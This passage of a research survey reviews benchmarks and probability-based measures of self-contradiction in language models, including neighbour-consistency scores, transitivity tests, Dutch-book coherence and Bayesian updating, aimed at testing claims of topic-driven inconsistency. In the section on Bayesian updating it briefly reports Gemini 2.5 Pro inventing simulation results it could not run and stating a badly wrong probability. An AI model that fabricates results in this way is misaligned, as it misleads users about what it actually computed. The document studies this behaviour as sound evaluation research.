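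Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, extended the idea from single implications to a neighbourhood of related facts. For example, they asked a model in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway line began, and it correctly answered "Belfast" every time. When they asked it separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no.

They built neighbourhoods like this for 2,000 facts, with about eight neighbours each. Some neighbours are yes-or-no questions about a property of the correct answer or about something that follows from it. Others are multiple-choice questions that distinguish it from similar things. The researchers asked the main question 30 times and each neighbour 10 times, and combined the results into a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

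*S* = *p** × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p** is the share of correct answers to the main question, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean, which one bad neighbour lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets its four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. The neighbours' ordinary average is 0.78, but the score is 0.65. If the model always gets any one neighbour wrong, the score is zero.

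To check that the score is meaningful, Xu and colleagues tried to get models to change correct answers. In a pilot study, they took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. For each question, they showed the model fabricated answers attributed to other AI systems, all making the same plausible mistake. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so consistently answering a question correctly did not mean that the model would keep its answer when shown contrary ones.

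The main experiment used four models and only questions that each model had answered correctly every time. The researchers compared the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour scores and the 35% with the lowest. When one other system disagreed or brought up a misleading fact, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by about 18% on the high-scoring facts and 29% on the low-scoring ones, and the other three models showed similar gaps. When all the other systems gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3 got 81% of the high-scoring facts right and 62% of the low-scoring ones. Both figures are far above the 33.8% in the pilot study, which used the same model and kind of pressure, so the pilot figure is a poor guide to how fragile such answers usually are.

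The fall in accuracy also measures how readily a model yields to pressure, as people do, when six others disagree with it. The Belfast answers are better evidence of contradiction because the model gave both without any pressure and they cannot both be true.

### Putting things in order

Transitivity allows a tester to find contradictions among many answers at once. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave 12 models sets of 20 things and asked, for every pair, which came first. You can draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier thing to the later one. If the arrows form a circle, so that *A* comes before *B*, *B* before *C* and *C* before *A*, the answers cannot all be true. A tester can find this contradiction without knowing the dates.

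To turn this into a score, the researchers arranged the things in an order that fitted most of the arrows and counted the arrows that still pointed backwards. They divided that count by *N*(*N* − 1)/2, the largest number of arrows they could need to reverse among *N* things (190 for 20 things). Finding the best order takes too much computation for large sets, so they used an approximation, which can make a model look somewhat more inconsistent than it is.

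No model was completely consistent. GPT-4o scored 1.1% (2 backward arrows) on a set of recent things, 4.2% (8) on a set from the arts and 13.7% (26) on a set of ancient things. Some smaller models scored over 60%.

GPT-4o was about thirteen times as inconsistent about the order of ancient events as about the order of recent ones, presumably because it has less information about ancient events. The order of ancient events isn't a sensitive topic, so a taboo is unlikely to explain the difference. A tester who compared a sensitive but obscure topic with a harmless, familiar one would see the same kind of difference and might wrongly attribute it to a taboo.

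Sensitive topics often involve comparisons too, such as which of two policies costs more or which of two countries has more crime. A tester could ask about every pair in such a set and every pair in an equally obscure set on a neutral topic. A circle does not show which of its answers is wrong, so measuring the direction of the error would need an extra step, such as checking whether the backward arrows usually favour the official view.

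### Producing an answer and then judging it

A model can also contradict itself by making something and then rejecting it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of 10 models to produce something with a stated property, then asked it whether the result had that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. Models sometimes rewrote the question correctly but then chose a different option.

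The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks. Because a model can agree with itself by luck, the researchers adjusted each raw rate of agreement *C* for the rate *p* that guessing would produce:

*C*adjusted = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

On a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 50%, a raw agreement rate of 80% becomes 0.6 after adjusting for guessing. Adjusted agreement varied a lot between tests. It was 0.89 when models had to give a valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they had to list several true examples.

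A disagreement here might mean that the model understands a concept differently when it writes than when it judges, or only that it made a mistake in writing. Suppose you ask a model for a false statement about heart attacks, but it accidentally writes a true one and then judges it true. The model didn't write what you asked for, but its beliefs about heart attacks don't conflict.

Agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their results with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for the models' scores on the original benchmarks. This makes sense because a model that holds a firm misconception will use it both to write an answer and to judge one.

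### Before and after a conversation grows

Hoffman's claim is about what happens to a conclusion later in the same conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, using a version of Twenty Questions. A model silently chose one of ten numbers or ten named things, and a second model tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the first model there which target it had chosen, then discarded the copy so that the reply could not influence the real game.

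Most models changed their target at least once in every game. GPT-4o changed it on 43% of turns when the target was a number and 23% when it was a named thing, although its visible answers never contradicted one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number on every turn but changed its named thing on only 12% of turns. Most of these runs used a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all random variation in the answers.

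These results don't show that the models held contradictory beliefs. The conversation contains no record of the choice, and after a few questions, several of the ten candidates usually fit all the answers so far. The model may never have chosen one, in which case there was no choice for its answers to contradict. Luo and colleagues report that models do keep to a target when the conversation states it. In Hoffman's conversations, the model drifted away from a conclusion it had already written down, so a missing record can't explain the drift.

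Testing his claim requires judging whether a later free-text answer fits an earlier conclusion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a scoring guide for a similar task, in which a model states something false and then answers a question that depends on it. A judge labels the later answer as consistent with the earlier claim, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. A separate label for hedges is sensible because sensitive topics produce many of them, but refusals can count as either hedged or incoherent, so a tester should count them separately.

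The guide would need one change before anyone used it on Hanson's or Hoffman's claims. Under it, the judge marks an answer as inconsistent if it contradicts the earlier claim or "aligns with mainstream/aligned views". The second criterion makes sense when the earlier claim is false and unpopular. But in a test of whether models return to the conventional view, it would count every conventional answer as a return, even one that fits the model's earlier reasoning.

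### Ability as a confounder

Models that are bad at a subject contradict themselves about it more, so ability is a confounder, meaning it can produce the predicted pattern by itself. If sensitive topics are also harder, models will contradict themselves more on those topics even if the sensitivity has no effect.

The neighbour score is particularly vulnerable to this because it counts correct answers rather than compatible ones. Suppose a model wrongly thinks that the railway began in Burnham Junction, and that Burnham Junction is in Waldo County but Belfast is not. Its beliefs are consistent, but it scores zero. The score also tends to be higher for better-known facts. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate the facts for popularity on a scale from 1 to 10, facts with high neighbour scores had a median rating of about 7, compared with about 4 for those with low scores.

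Some of the relational tasks have the same problem. Lin and Tao's group gave the models enough information to work out every relationship in the family-tree questions, then counted wrong answers. The resulting inconsistency scores, which ranged from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for a small DeepSeek model, are therefore ordinary error rates. Their scores on the ordering tasks don't depend on an answer key.

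Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the measurement altogether. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, then checked whether a model's belief stays the same as the text it is given gets longer. Suppose a model has to choose one of three equally good routes to a station. Its choice doesn't show whether it is good at finding routes. If it later reasons as though it had chosen a different route, it has been inconsistent, and a lack of skill in making the first choice can't be the reason, because any choice would have been correct.

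Once ability was accounted for, larger models were not necessarily more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent, but the same models also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers need not occur together.

This design would be hard to apply to a disputed policy, where the options are rarely equally good. A tester can still borrow the principle by building later questions from the model's earlier answers instead of an answer key. If the model answers that the railway began in Burnham Junction, the tester can ask whether Burnham Junction is in Waldo County. If it answers that licensing hairdressers makes customers safer, the tester can ask what that implies about injury rates in places without licences. The control items still have to match the target items in difficulty,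 since a model that reasons badly will also fail to infer what follows from its own answers.

### Turning free text into logic

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but people rarely ask chatbots such questions, and Hoffman's claim is about long answers. To find contradictions in long answers automatically, researchers translate the answers into logical statements, as in *Incoherent by Design?*, the study of moral scenarios.

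In the usual procedure, a program (often another language model) splits the answer into separate claims and replaces each with a symbol, using the same symbol wherever a claim recurs. A solver then checks whether the statements could all be true together.

Suppose a model writes that lying is wrong, and later that you should lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The program might turn the first sentence into "for every lie, telling it is wrong" and the second into "telling this lie is not wrong". The solver correctly reports that these contradict each other. But the translation created the contradiction by adding "every", which the model didn't write. Most people who say that lying is wrong allow exceptions.

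A program can also drop words like "usually" or "in rich countries", treat an opinion the model was only reporting as the model's own, or give the same symbol to two different ideas. For example, if a model writes that licences don't reduce injuries but do protect the public, the second claim may refer to protection from fraud. A program that uses one symbol for both kinds of protection will report a contradiction.

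The instructions for the checking step can cause errors too. *LogicTrack* (2026), a method for auditing models' reasoning with logic solvers, also uses a language model to check whether an assumption conflicts with its context. In one example in the instructions, the context is that a dog is round and a cat is green, and the assumption is that "we don't know if cat is round". The instructions label this inconsistent because the assumption introduces something that the context doesn't mention. That may be a reasonable way to catch models that make things up, but the assumption describes the context accurately and doesn't contradict it. A tester who counted such cases as contradictions would overcount them.

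Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a program turns 5% of claims into their opposites at random. Two claims that agree will then look contradictory whenever the program reverses exactly one of them, which happens 9.5% of the time. In a group of five claims that must all agree, an apparent contradiction will turn up 23% of the time, even if the model is consistent.

If these errors were equally common on all topics, the control items would reveal them. But models tend to give longer and more qualified answers on sensitive topics, and translation loses those qualifications. False contradictions would then be concentrated in the target items, which is the same pattern that the claim predicts.

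A tester can measure translation errors by having people write consistent answers in the same cautious style, on both target and control topics, and putting them through the same procedure. Any contradictions it finds are translation errors. People should also read a sample of the contradictions found in the model's own answers, without knowing which topics are the target topics. A simpler check is to show the model the two claims that the program extracted and ask whether it accepts each. If it rejects one as a misreading, the tester should check the original text before counting the contradiction.

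### Which benchmarks could detect a pattern

As they stand, none of these benchmarks can test a claim of structured inconsistency, because none comes with a prediction about which topics will produce contradictions. Some would need only new questions to test such a claim.

Implication tests are the best starting point because they compare different claims, produce a result for each item, and let the tester write matching items about chicken and glue. The neighbour method asks more questions about each fact, so a single misread question matters less, but the tester should count answers that are consistent with each other rather than correct answers. Ordering tests would work well for topics with many things to compare, and they need no answer key.

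Tests of producing and judging also give results for each concept, so a tester could sort them by topic. I expect the sorted results would be hard to interpret, though, because models may write worse examples on topics where developers have trained them to be careful.

The method of Wu and colleagues scores each question and could show that answers on sensitive topics are less stable, but not that they contradict one another. The guessing games yield only an overall rate, since their targets have no subject matter that could be taboo. The method of Tsujimura's group guards best against differences in ability, and it would be valuable for testing Hoffman's claim if someone could write sensitive questions with several equally correct answers.

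| Benchmark | Relation tested | Models | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-contextual consistency (Wu and colleagues) | Same answer with and without a harmless extra sentence | 16 models, plus 10 more on one set of questions | Whether answers to different questions conflict |
| Leap-of-Thought items (*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*) | Implication | Claude and Mistral models | What happens when the model rejects the link between the claims |
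| Neighbor-Consistency Belief (Xu and colleagues) | Correct answers to a question and its neighbours | Qwen2.5, two versions of Qwen3, OLMo 2 | Whether a model with wrong beliefs is consistent |
| Simple relational tasks (Lin and colleagues) | Transitivity | 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Which answer in a circle is wrong |
| Generator-evaluator self-consistency (Mancoridis and Hitzig) | Producing and judging | 10 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Whether the model misunderstood the concept or just wrote a bad example |
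| Hidden-target games (Luo and colleagues) | Same target throughout a conversation | GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whether the model ever chose a target |
| Questions with no wrong option (Tsujimura and colleagues) | Same belief before and after the text grows | Models of different sizes, some with extra training on code and mathematics | How models behave when one option is better supported than the others |

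## Measuring incoherence in stated probabilities

Yes-or-no questions can make a coherent model look contradictory. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that ten minutes at 145°F kills as many bacteria as a moment at 165°F, and 70% to the claim that methods which kill equally many bacteria protect equally well. Because the two claims may be false in different cases, the model can coherently give a probability as low as 40% to the conclusion that these two methods protect equally well. If forced to answer yes or no, a model that gives the conclusion 40% will answer yes to both claims and no to the conclusion, which an implication test will count as a contradiction.

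Yes-or-no answers can also hide a contradiction. If a model gives a policy a 90% chance of working, but its other answers imply 55%, the yes-or-no answer is yes in both cases. This matters for Hanson's claim because facts about a policy usually make a conclusion less likely without ruling it out.

Probabilities avoid both problems, but the tester then needs a common scale for comparing different kinds of incoherence. A model might give an event and its negation a total of 110%, or give a whole event a probability three percentage points higher than the sum of its parts, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Researchers usually compare such errors by calculating how much money someone could make by betting against the model.

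### Betting against a model

We can treat each probability that a model states as a price. A model that gives a 60% probability of rain tomorrow should accept a price of 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. If it also gives a 60% probability of no rain, it should accept the same price for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bettor can then sell it both tickets for $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a Dutch book.

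Bruno de Finetti published the theorem that makes this useful in 1937. In the version given in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a forecaster's probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. One direction is easy to see. If the prices all come from one probability distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Every combination of bets does too, so none can win in every case. The other direction is more surprising, because it means that any incoherence, however well hidden in a large set of answers, lets someone make a guaranteed profit.

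A bettor can also profit from the 45-point residual in the licensing example. The bettor sells the model a $1 ticket on licensing making customers safer for 75 cents, the model's direct answer, then buys two conditional tickets on the same outcome from the model. One costs 20 cents and counts only if injuries are just as common without licences (the injury claim). The other costs 70 cents and counts only if they aren't. The model refunds whichever doesn't count. The one that counts pays out exactly when the first ticket does, so the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 55 cents if the injury claim is true and 5 cents if it is false. To even this out, the bettor also sells the model half a ticket on the injury claim for 40 cents, since the model gave that claim 80%. The bettor pays out 50 cents on this half ticket if the claim is true, so the profit is 45 cents in both cases, the same as the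 residual.

The profit is only a unit of measurement, since the model isn't really buying anything and nobody could settle a bet about whether licensing makes customers safer. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that the profit measures a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs.

### A market that moves its prices

Researchers tested language models against the rules of probability before they had agreed on a unit for measuring incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar mention a 2023 paper by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, which measured the probabilistic consistency of language models and explored ways to improve it. Another early project devised a different score for each rule, so nobody could add or compare the scores.

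Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these scores with a betting profit. At fixed prices a bettor could repeat a winning bet forever, so the paper limits the profit by imagining a market maker, a dealer who raises the price of a ticket as people buy it. This kind of market maker comes from Hanson's earlier work on prediction markets. A bettor who moves the price of something from *p*₀ to *p*′ earns log *p*′ − log *p*₀ if it turns out true, where log is the natural logarithm. The violation score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

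When a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the score has an exact formula:

*V* = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The formula comes from finding the coherent pair of prices at which the bettor earns the same whether or not the event happens. If *p* and *q* are both 0.55, each square root is about 0.4975, their sum is about 0.9950, and *V* is about 0.0101.

You can get the same number by following the bets. The bettor moves both prices from 0.55 to 0.50, which loses log(0.55/0.50), or 0.0953, on the claim that turns out true and gains log(0.50/0.45), or 0.1054, on the false one. The net gain is 0.0101 whichever claim is true.

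Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score reaches 0.01, a threshold they chose to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. This threshold is a convention, and a tester could reasonably choose another before seeing any answers.

They wrote ten checks, including negation, paraphrase, implication, several rules about "and" and "or", and the rule that produces the residual in the licensing example. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several Llama 3.1 models and OpenAI's o1 models about future events, with each question asked separately. On questions from prediction websites, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 47% of the checks that use the rule from the licensing example.

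It failed only 27% of the implication checks, but this doesn't show that it was better at implication, because those checks are easier to pass. They require only that the implied event be at least as probable as the event that implies it, so an error in the right direction passes. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to exactly 100%, so an error in either direction can fail. A tester should therefore compare target and control items on the same check. The failure rates may also be somewhat too high because GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and some of the supposed negations may not have been exact, even though another model call rejected questions that didn't fit the intended relation.

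Forecasters with lower violation scores generally made more accurate forecasts, but the correlation depended a lot on the rule and the questions. It was strongest for the rule that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For that rule, it was 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

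Coherence does not seem to cause accuracy, though. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that used arbitrage between GPT-4o-mini's answers to correct them. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers accept that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both. A model could also pass the negation, paraphrase and licensing checks by answering 50% to every question.

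### Distance from the nearest coherent forecast

Paleka and colleagues check one relation at a time. Andrews and Sarkar search for the best combination of bets across a whole set of events, so they also catch any incoherence that appears only across several relations taken together. Their bettor faces fixed prices and can stake only one unit in total.

Suppose the model states probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for *n* events. Together, the events divide everything that could happen into a finite list of cases. Write *M*ᵢⱼ = 1 if event *i* happens in case *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes *b*ᵢ on event *i*, with a negative number for a bet against it. The measure is the profit that the bettor can guarantee in the worst case:

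profit = max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

A computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, *z* is a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by its usual daily variation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for *z* falling between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111.

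The same number is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one answer. The two parts sum to 0.0334 less than the whole. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which agree apart from rounding. Any other repair changes at least one of the numbers by more.

This is true in general. Imagine that the bettor plays against an opponent who chooses what happens, possibly at random with whatever probabilities the opponent likes. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, implies that the guaranteed profit is the same if the opponent has to choose those probabilities first. The bettor's best reply is then to stake everything on the event where the opponent's probability differs most from the model's, and the average profit is the size of that difference. So the opponent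 chooses the coherent probabilities that make the largest difference as small as possible:

profit = min over coherent forecasts *c* of max over *i* of |*c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

This version is easier to interpret. A profit of 0.05 means that no coherent forecast comes within 5 points of all the model's answers.

### Which measure to use

The two measures can disagree about which answers are worse. This table applies both to an event and its negation:

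| Event | Negation | Paleka and colleagues | Andrews and Sarkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 89% | 1% | 0.057 | 0.050 |

The last three pairs each miss 100% by ten points, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure treats them alike. Paleka and colleagues think this is a fault, because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. That is often right, but the logarithmic score can mislead someone comparing topics. If a model gives more extreme probabilities on sensitive topics than on the control topics, the score will be higher on the sensitive ones even if the gaps are the same size. The fixed-stake measure can also mislead, because adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it. The target and control sets therefore need the same number of events with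 the same logical relations.

Neither measure can replace the residual as the main test of Hanson's claim, because a guaranteed profit is never negative. Suppose a model's answers to a question and its negation are each 5 points too high or 5 points too low at random. The two answers add up to 110% a quarter of the time, 90% a quarter of the time and 100% otherwise. The average gap is zero, but the average profit on the fixed-stake measure is 0.025. A signed residual lets random errors cancel out, and it shows whether the direct answer leans towards the consensus. The size of the profit doesn't show this, though the bets themselves do, since the bettor sells whatever the model overprices.

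### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because the logical relations between the events are known by construction. They picked 50 trading dates from August to December 2025, and two stocks on each date. For each of the 100 stock-days, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. Including the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

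GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent. Its profit averaged 0.0021 and reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994, so making its forecasts coherent would typically require moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The other thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fell in between.

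Accuracy varied much less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The range is narrow partly because nobody predicts next-day stock returns very well, and some of the models may have seen the returns in training. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order).

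This hundredfold range on a subject with no obvious taboo is another reason to compare each model's answers on target items with its own answers on control items.

Richer logical relations also produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the average profit for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Some of that rise could have come from asking more questions, so they also compared sets of eight events. The probabilities were still less coherent for the sets with one extra equation to satisfy. Public policy involves many connected claims, so comparing it with controls that have simpler connections would make incoherence about policy look worse than it is.

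Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. If random variation had caused the incoherence, averaging should have removed much of it. The incoherence was therefore repeatable, but Andrews and Sarkar used the same wording each time, so this does not establish a persistent inconsistency.

Their other results suggest that some of it would disappear if the wording changed. They added one of seven irrelevant notes to the questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of the notes increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving the user's gut feeling as a probability of around 70%. They don't say why the second note had this effect, but an obvious explanation is that it pulled every answer towards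 70%, including the probabilities for both an event and its negation.

Relevant information could also raise incoherence. Telling the model the company's name raised it a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Questions about sensitive topics tend to include more names, news and emotional content than questions about neutral topics such as glue. A tester should include the same kinds of material in the control questions. Otherwise, the material rather than the topic may cause any extra incoherence.

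All of these variations used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. Less coherent models may respond differently.

### Asking separately and asking together

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one message, in a random order, its incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced the incoherence, but asking about two loosely related events together increased it, so the improvement depended on which questions were asked together.

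Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with three other models and questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: two wordings of one event must get the same probability, probabilities that cover every possibility must add up to 100%, and a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film must be at least as likely to score 90% or higher with critics as to score 95% or higher. In separate conversations, the models' answers broke most of the rules more than half the time. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in only one of the 30.

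Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation, shared across conversations, to apply them to. This seems fair. A person who gives two incompatible estimates a year apart may have worked each one out from scratch, and would probably fix them on seeing both. We would say that the person had failed to connect two answers rather than held contradictory beliefs all year. The case for contradictory beliefs is even weaker for a model if, as some philosophers think, separate conversations involve separate believers.

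Coherent answers within a single conversation don't show that a model has coherent beliefs. If an earlier answer in the conversation gave an event a probability of 62%, the model only has to subtract to give the negation 38%, even if the 62% was made up.

A tester should therefore ask the same questions both separately and together, and compare the results. If asking separately produces residuals on policies and controls alike, and asking together removes them, the model has a general difficulty connecting its answers. If the residuals appear mainly on policies but still disappear when the questions are asked together, that would be a mild structured inconsistency. Hanson's claim makes the stronger prediction that residuals on policies will remain under joint questioning more often than residuals on controls.

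A model can become coherent by changing the wrong answer. In the licensing example, the model could lower its direct answer from 75% to 30%. But it could also keep the 75% and raise its probability that licensing makes customers safer, given that injuries are just as common without it, from 20% to about 76%. All four answers would then be coherent, but they would imply that equal injury rates are slight evidence that licensing makes customers safer, since the model's probability if the rates differ is still only 70%.

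No measure of coherence will detect this. The tester has to record the model's answers from separate sessions and see which ones change when it answers all the questions together. If the model usually changes its verdict on the control topics but its answers about the supporting facts on the policies, that would be good evidence of the pressure Hanson describes.

### Changing a probability after new evidence

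Pointing out a conflict gives the model something new to consider, and probability theory has a rule for that too. Suppose a model gives 75% to "licensing makes customers safer", and then reads a new study that found equal injury rates with and without licences. Beforehand, the model said there was a 20% chance that a study would find this if licensing does make customers safer, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem combines these three answers:

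0.75 × 0.2 / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.5

The model should now say 50%. If it says 72%, it has given the study much less weight than its own earlier answers require.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's stated probabilities deviate from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team multiplied the initial probabilities that a model gave to four fixed hypotheses by the probabilities it gave to the evidence under each one, then compared the result with the probabilities it gave after seeing the evidence. They tried several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some led to nearly perfect updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned.

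The rules of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on the tasks that depended on the updated beliefs. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so correct arithmetic leads to worse answers. This is a serious problem for using a residual to show that a model's verdict is mistaken, because the residual's implied answer comes from several stated probabilities, and a model may be worse at stating those than at judging the question directly.

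*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared five families of models trained only on text prediction and found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely when updating. Updating also depends on whether the model can reason at length before it answers. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the statistics for some invented proteins and one measurement, and asked which protein the measurement came from. The exact answer was 97% for one protein and 3% for another. Gemma gave 64% and 36% without reasoning, and the exact answer with it.

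A tester should try both settings, since a residual that vanishes when the model has room to calculate was probably an arithmetic error. But the tester should ask the model only for the separate probabilities and work out what they imply with a calculator, rather than have the model do it. On a harder version of the protein problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed to run a simulation, but it had no way to run one. It invented the results and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%.

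## Separating ambiguous prompts and unstable answers from persistent inconsistency

A residual shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but the model need not hold conflicting views. It may have answered a different question from the one the tester meant to ask, or it may answer the same question differently each time. Instability is easier to deal with, because a tester can repeat the question and average the answers. Repeating an ambiguous question usually produces the same misreading, so the ambiguity can look like a persistent inconsistency. If the unintended reading is more likely on some topics than on others, the inconsistency can even look structured.

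### A dispute about users' false beliefs

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) describes KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, built by putting 500 true and 500 false statements into 13 kinds of question. In the disputed kind, the user states a belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so.

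Models often answered no when the belief was false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the journal version of the study, which covered 24 models. Newer models (GPT-4o and later) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), newer models were only 1.6% less accurate if it was false, and older models were 15.5% less accurate.

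The result for Mary suggests that the newer models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Denying that the user holds a stated belief, mainly when that belief is false, may therefore not be a structured inconsistency, although it looks like one. Suzgun and colleagues noted that the models were correcting the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested that remark in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave KaBLE's question to ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, replacing "believe" with each of 18 expressions. For each one, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. The gap was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning the models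 did better when the claim was false.

That reversal is good evidence that the models were judging whether the user was right. A model doing this would answer yes when a user doubts a falsehood, because the user is right, and no when a user doubts a truth, so the gap should reverse for expressions of doubt. If the models instead had trouble with beliefs about false things, they should have done worse on false claims here too.

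Nguyen and Salim also had another model sort 9,000 of the written-out explanations that came with the answers. In 42.9% of them, the model had checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. As the researchers point out, something in the question might have caused both the fact-checking and the wrong answer, so they also tried adding instructions. This table gives the average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

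| Added instruction | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% | 37.9 |
| You must check facts | 84.4% | 37.2% | 47.2 |
| You may or may not check facts | 87.1% | 56.8% | 30.3 |
| Your job is not to check facts | 94.5% | 80.7% | 13.8 |

*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an abstract of the same study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers nine models and reports a rise from 51% to 88% on false claims when the instruction ruled out fact-checking. The effect is about the same size, although the set of models differs.

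The evidence from inside the networks is weaker. As a model produces each word, its attention mechanism determines how much weight the earlier words get. When the user's belief was false, the claim itself got more weight in questions the models answered wrongly than in those they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models. Nguyen and Salim then reduced that weight while the models were answering. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, while its accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell by only about one percentage point. None of the other nine models improved by more than about one percentage point.

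### What survives of the original finding

KaBLE's observation replicates with the original wording. Ten models again acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones, and the gap remained when the researchers moved "Yes" elsewhere in the list of options. The gap also matters in practice, since a patient who asks an assistant to record a mistaken belief may get a correction instead.

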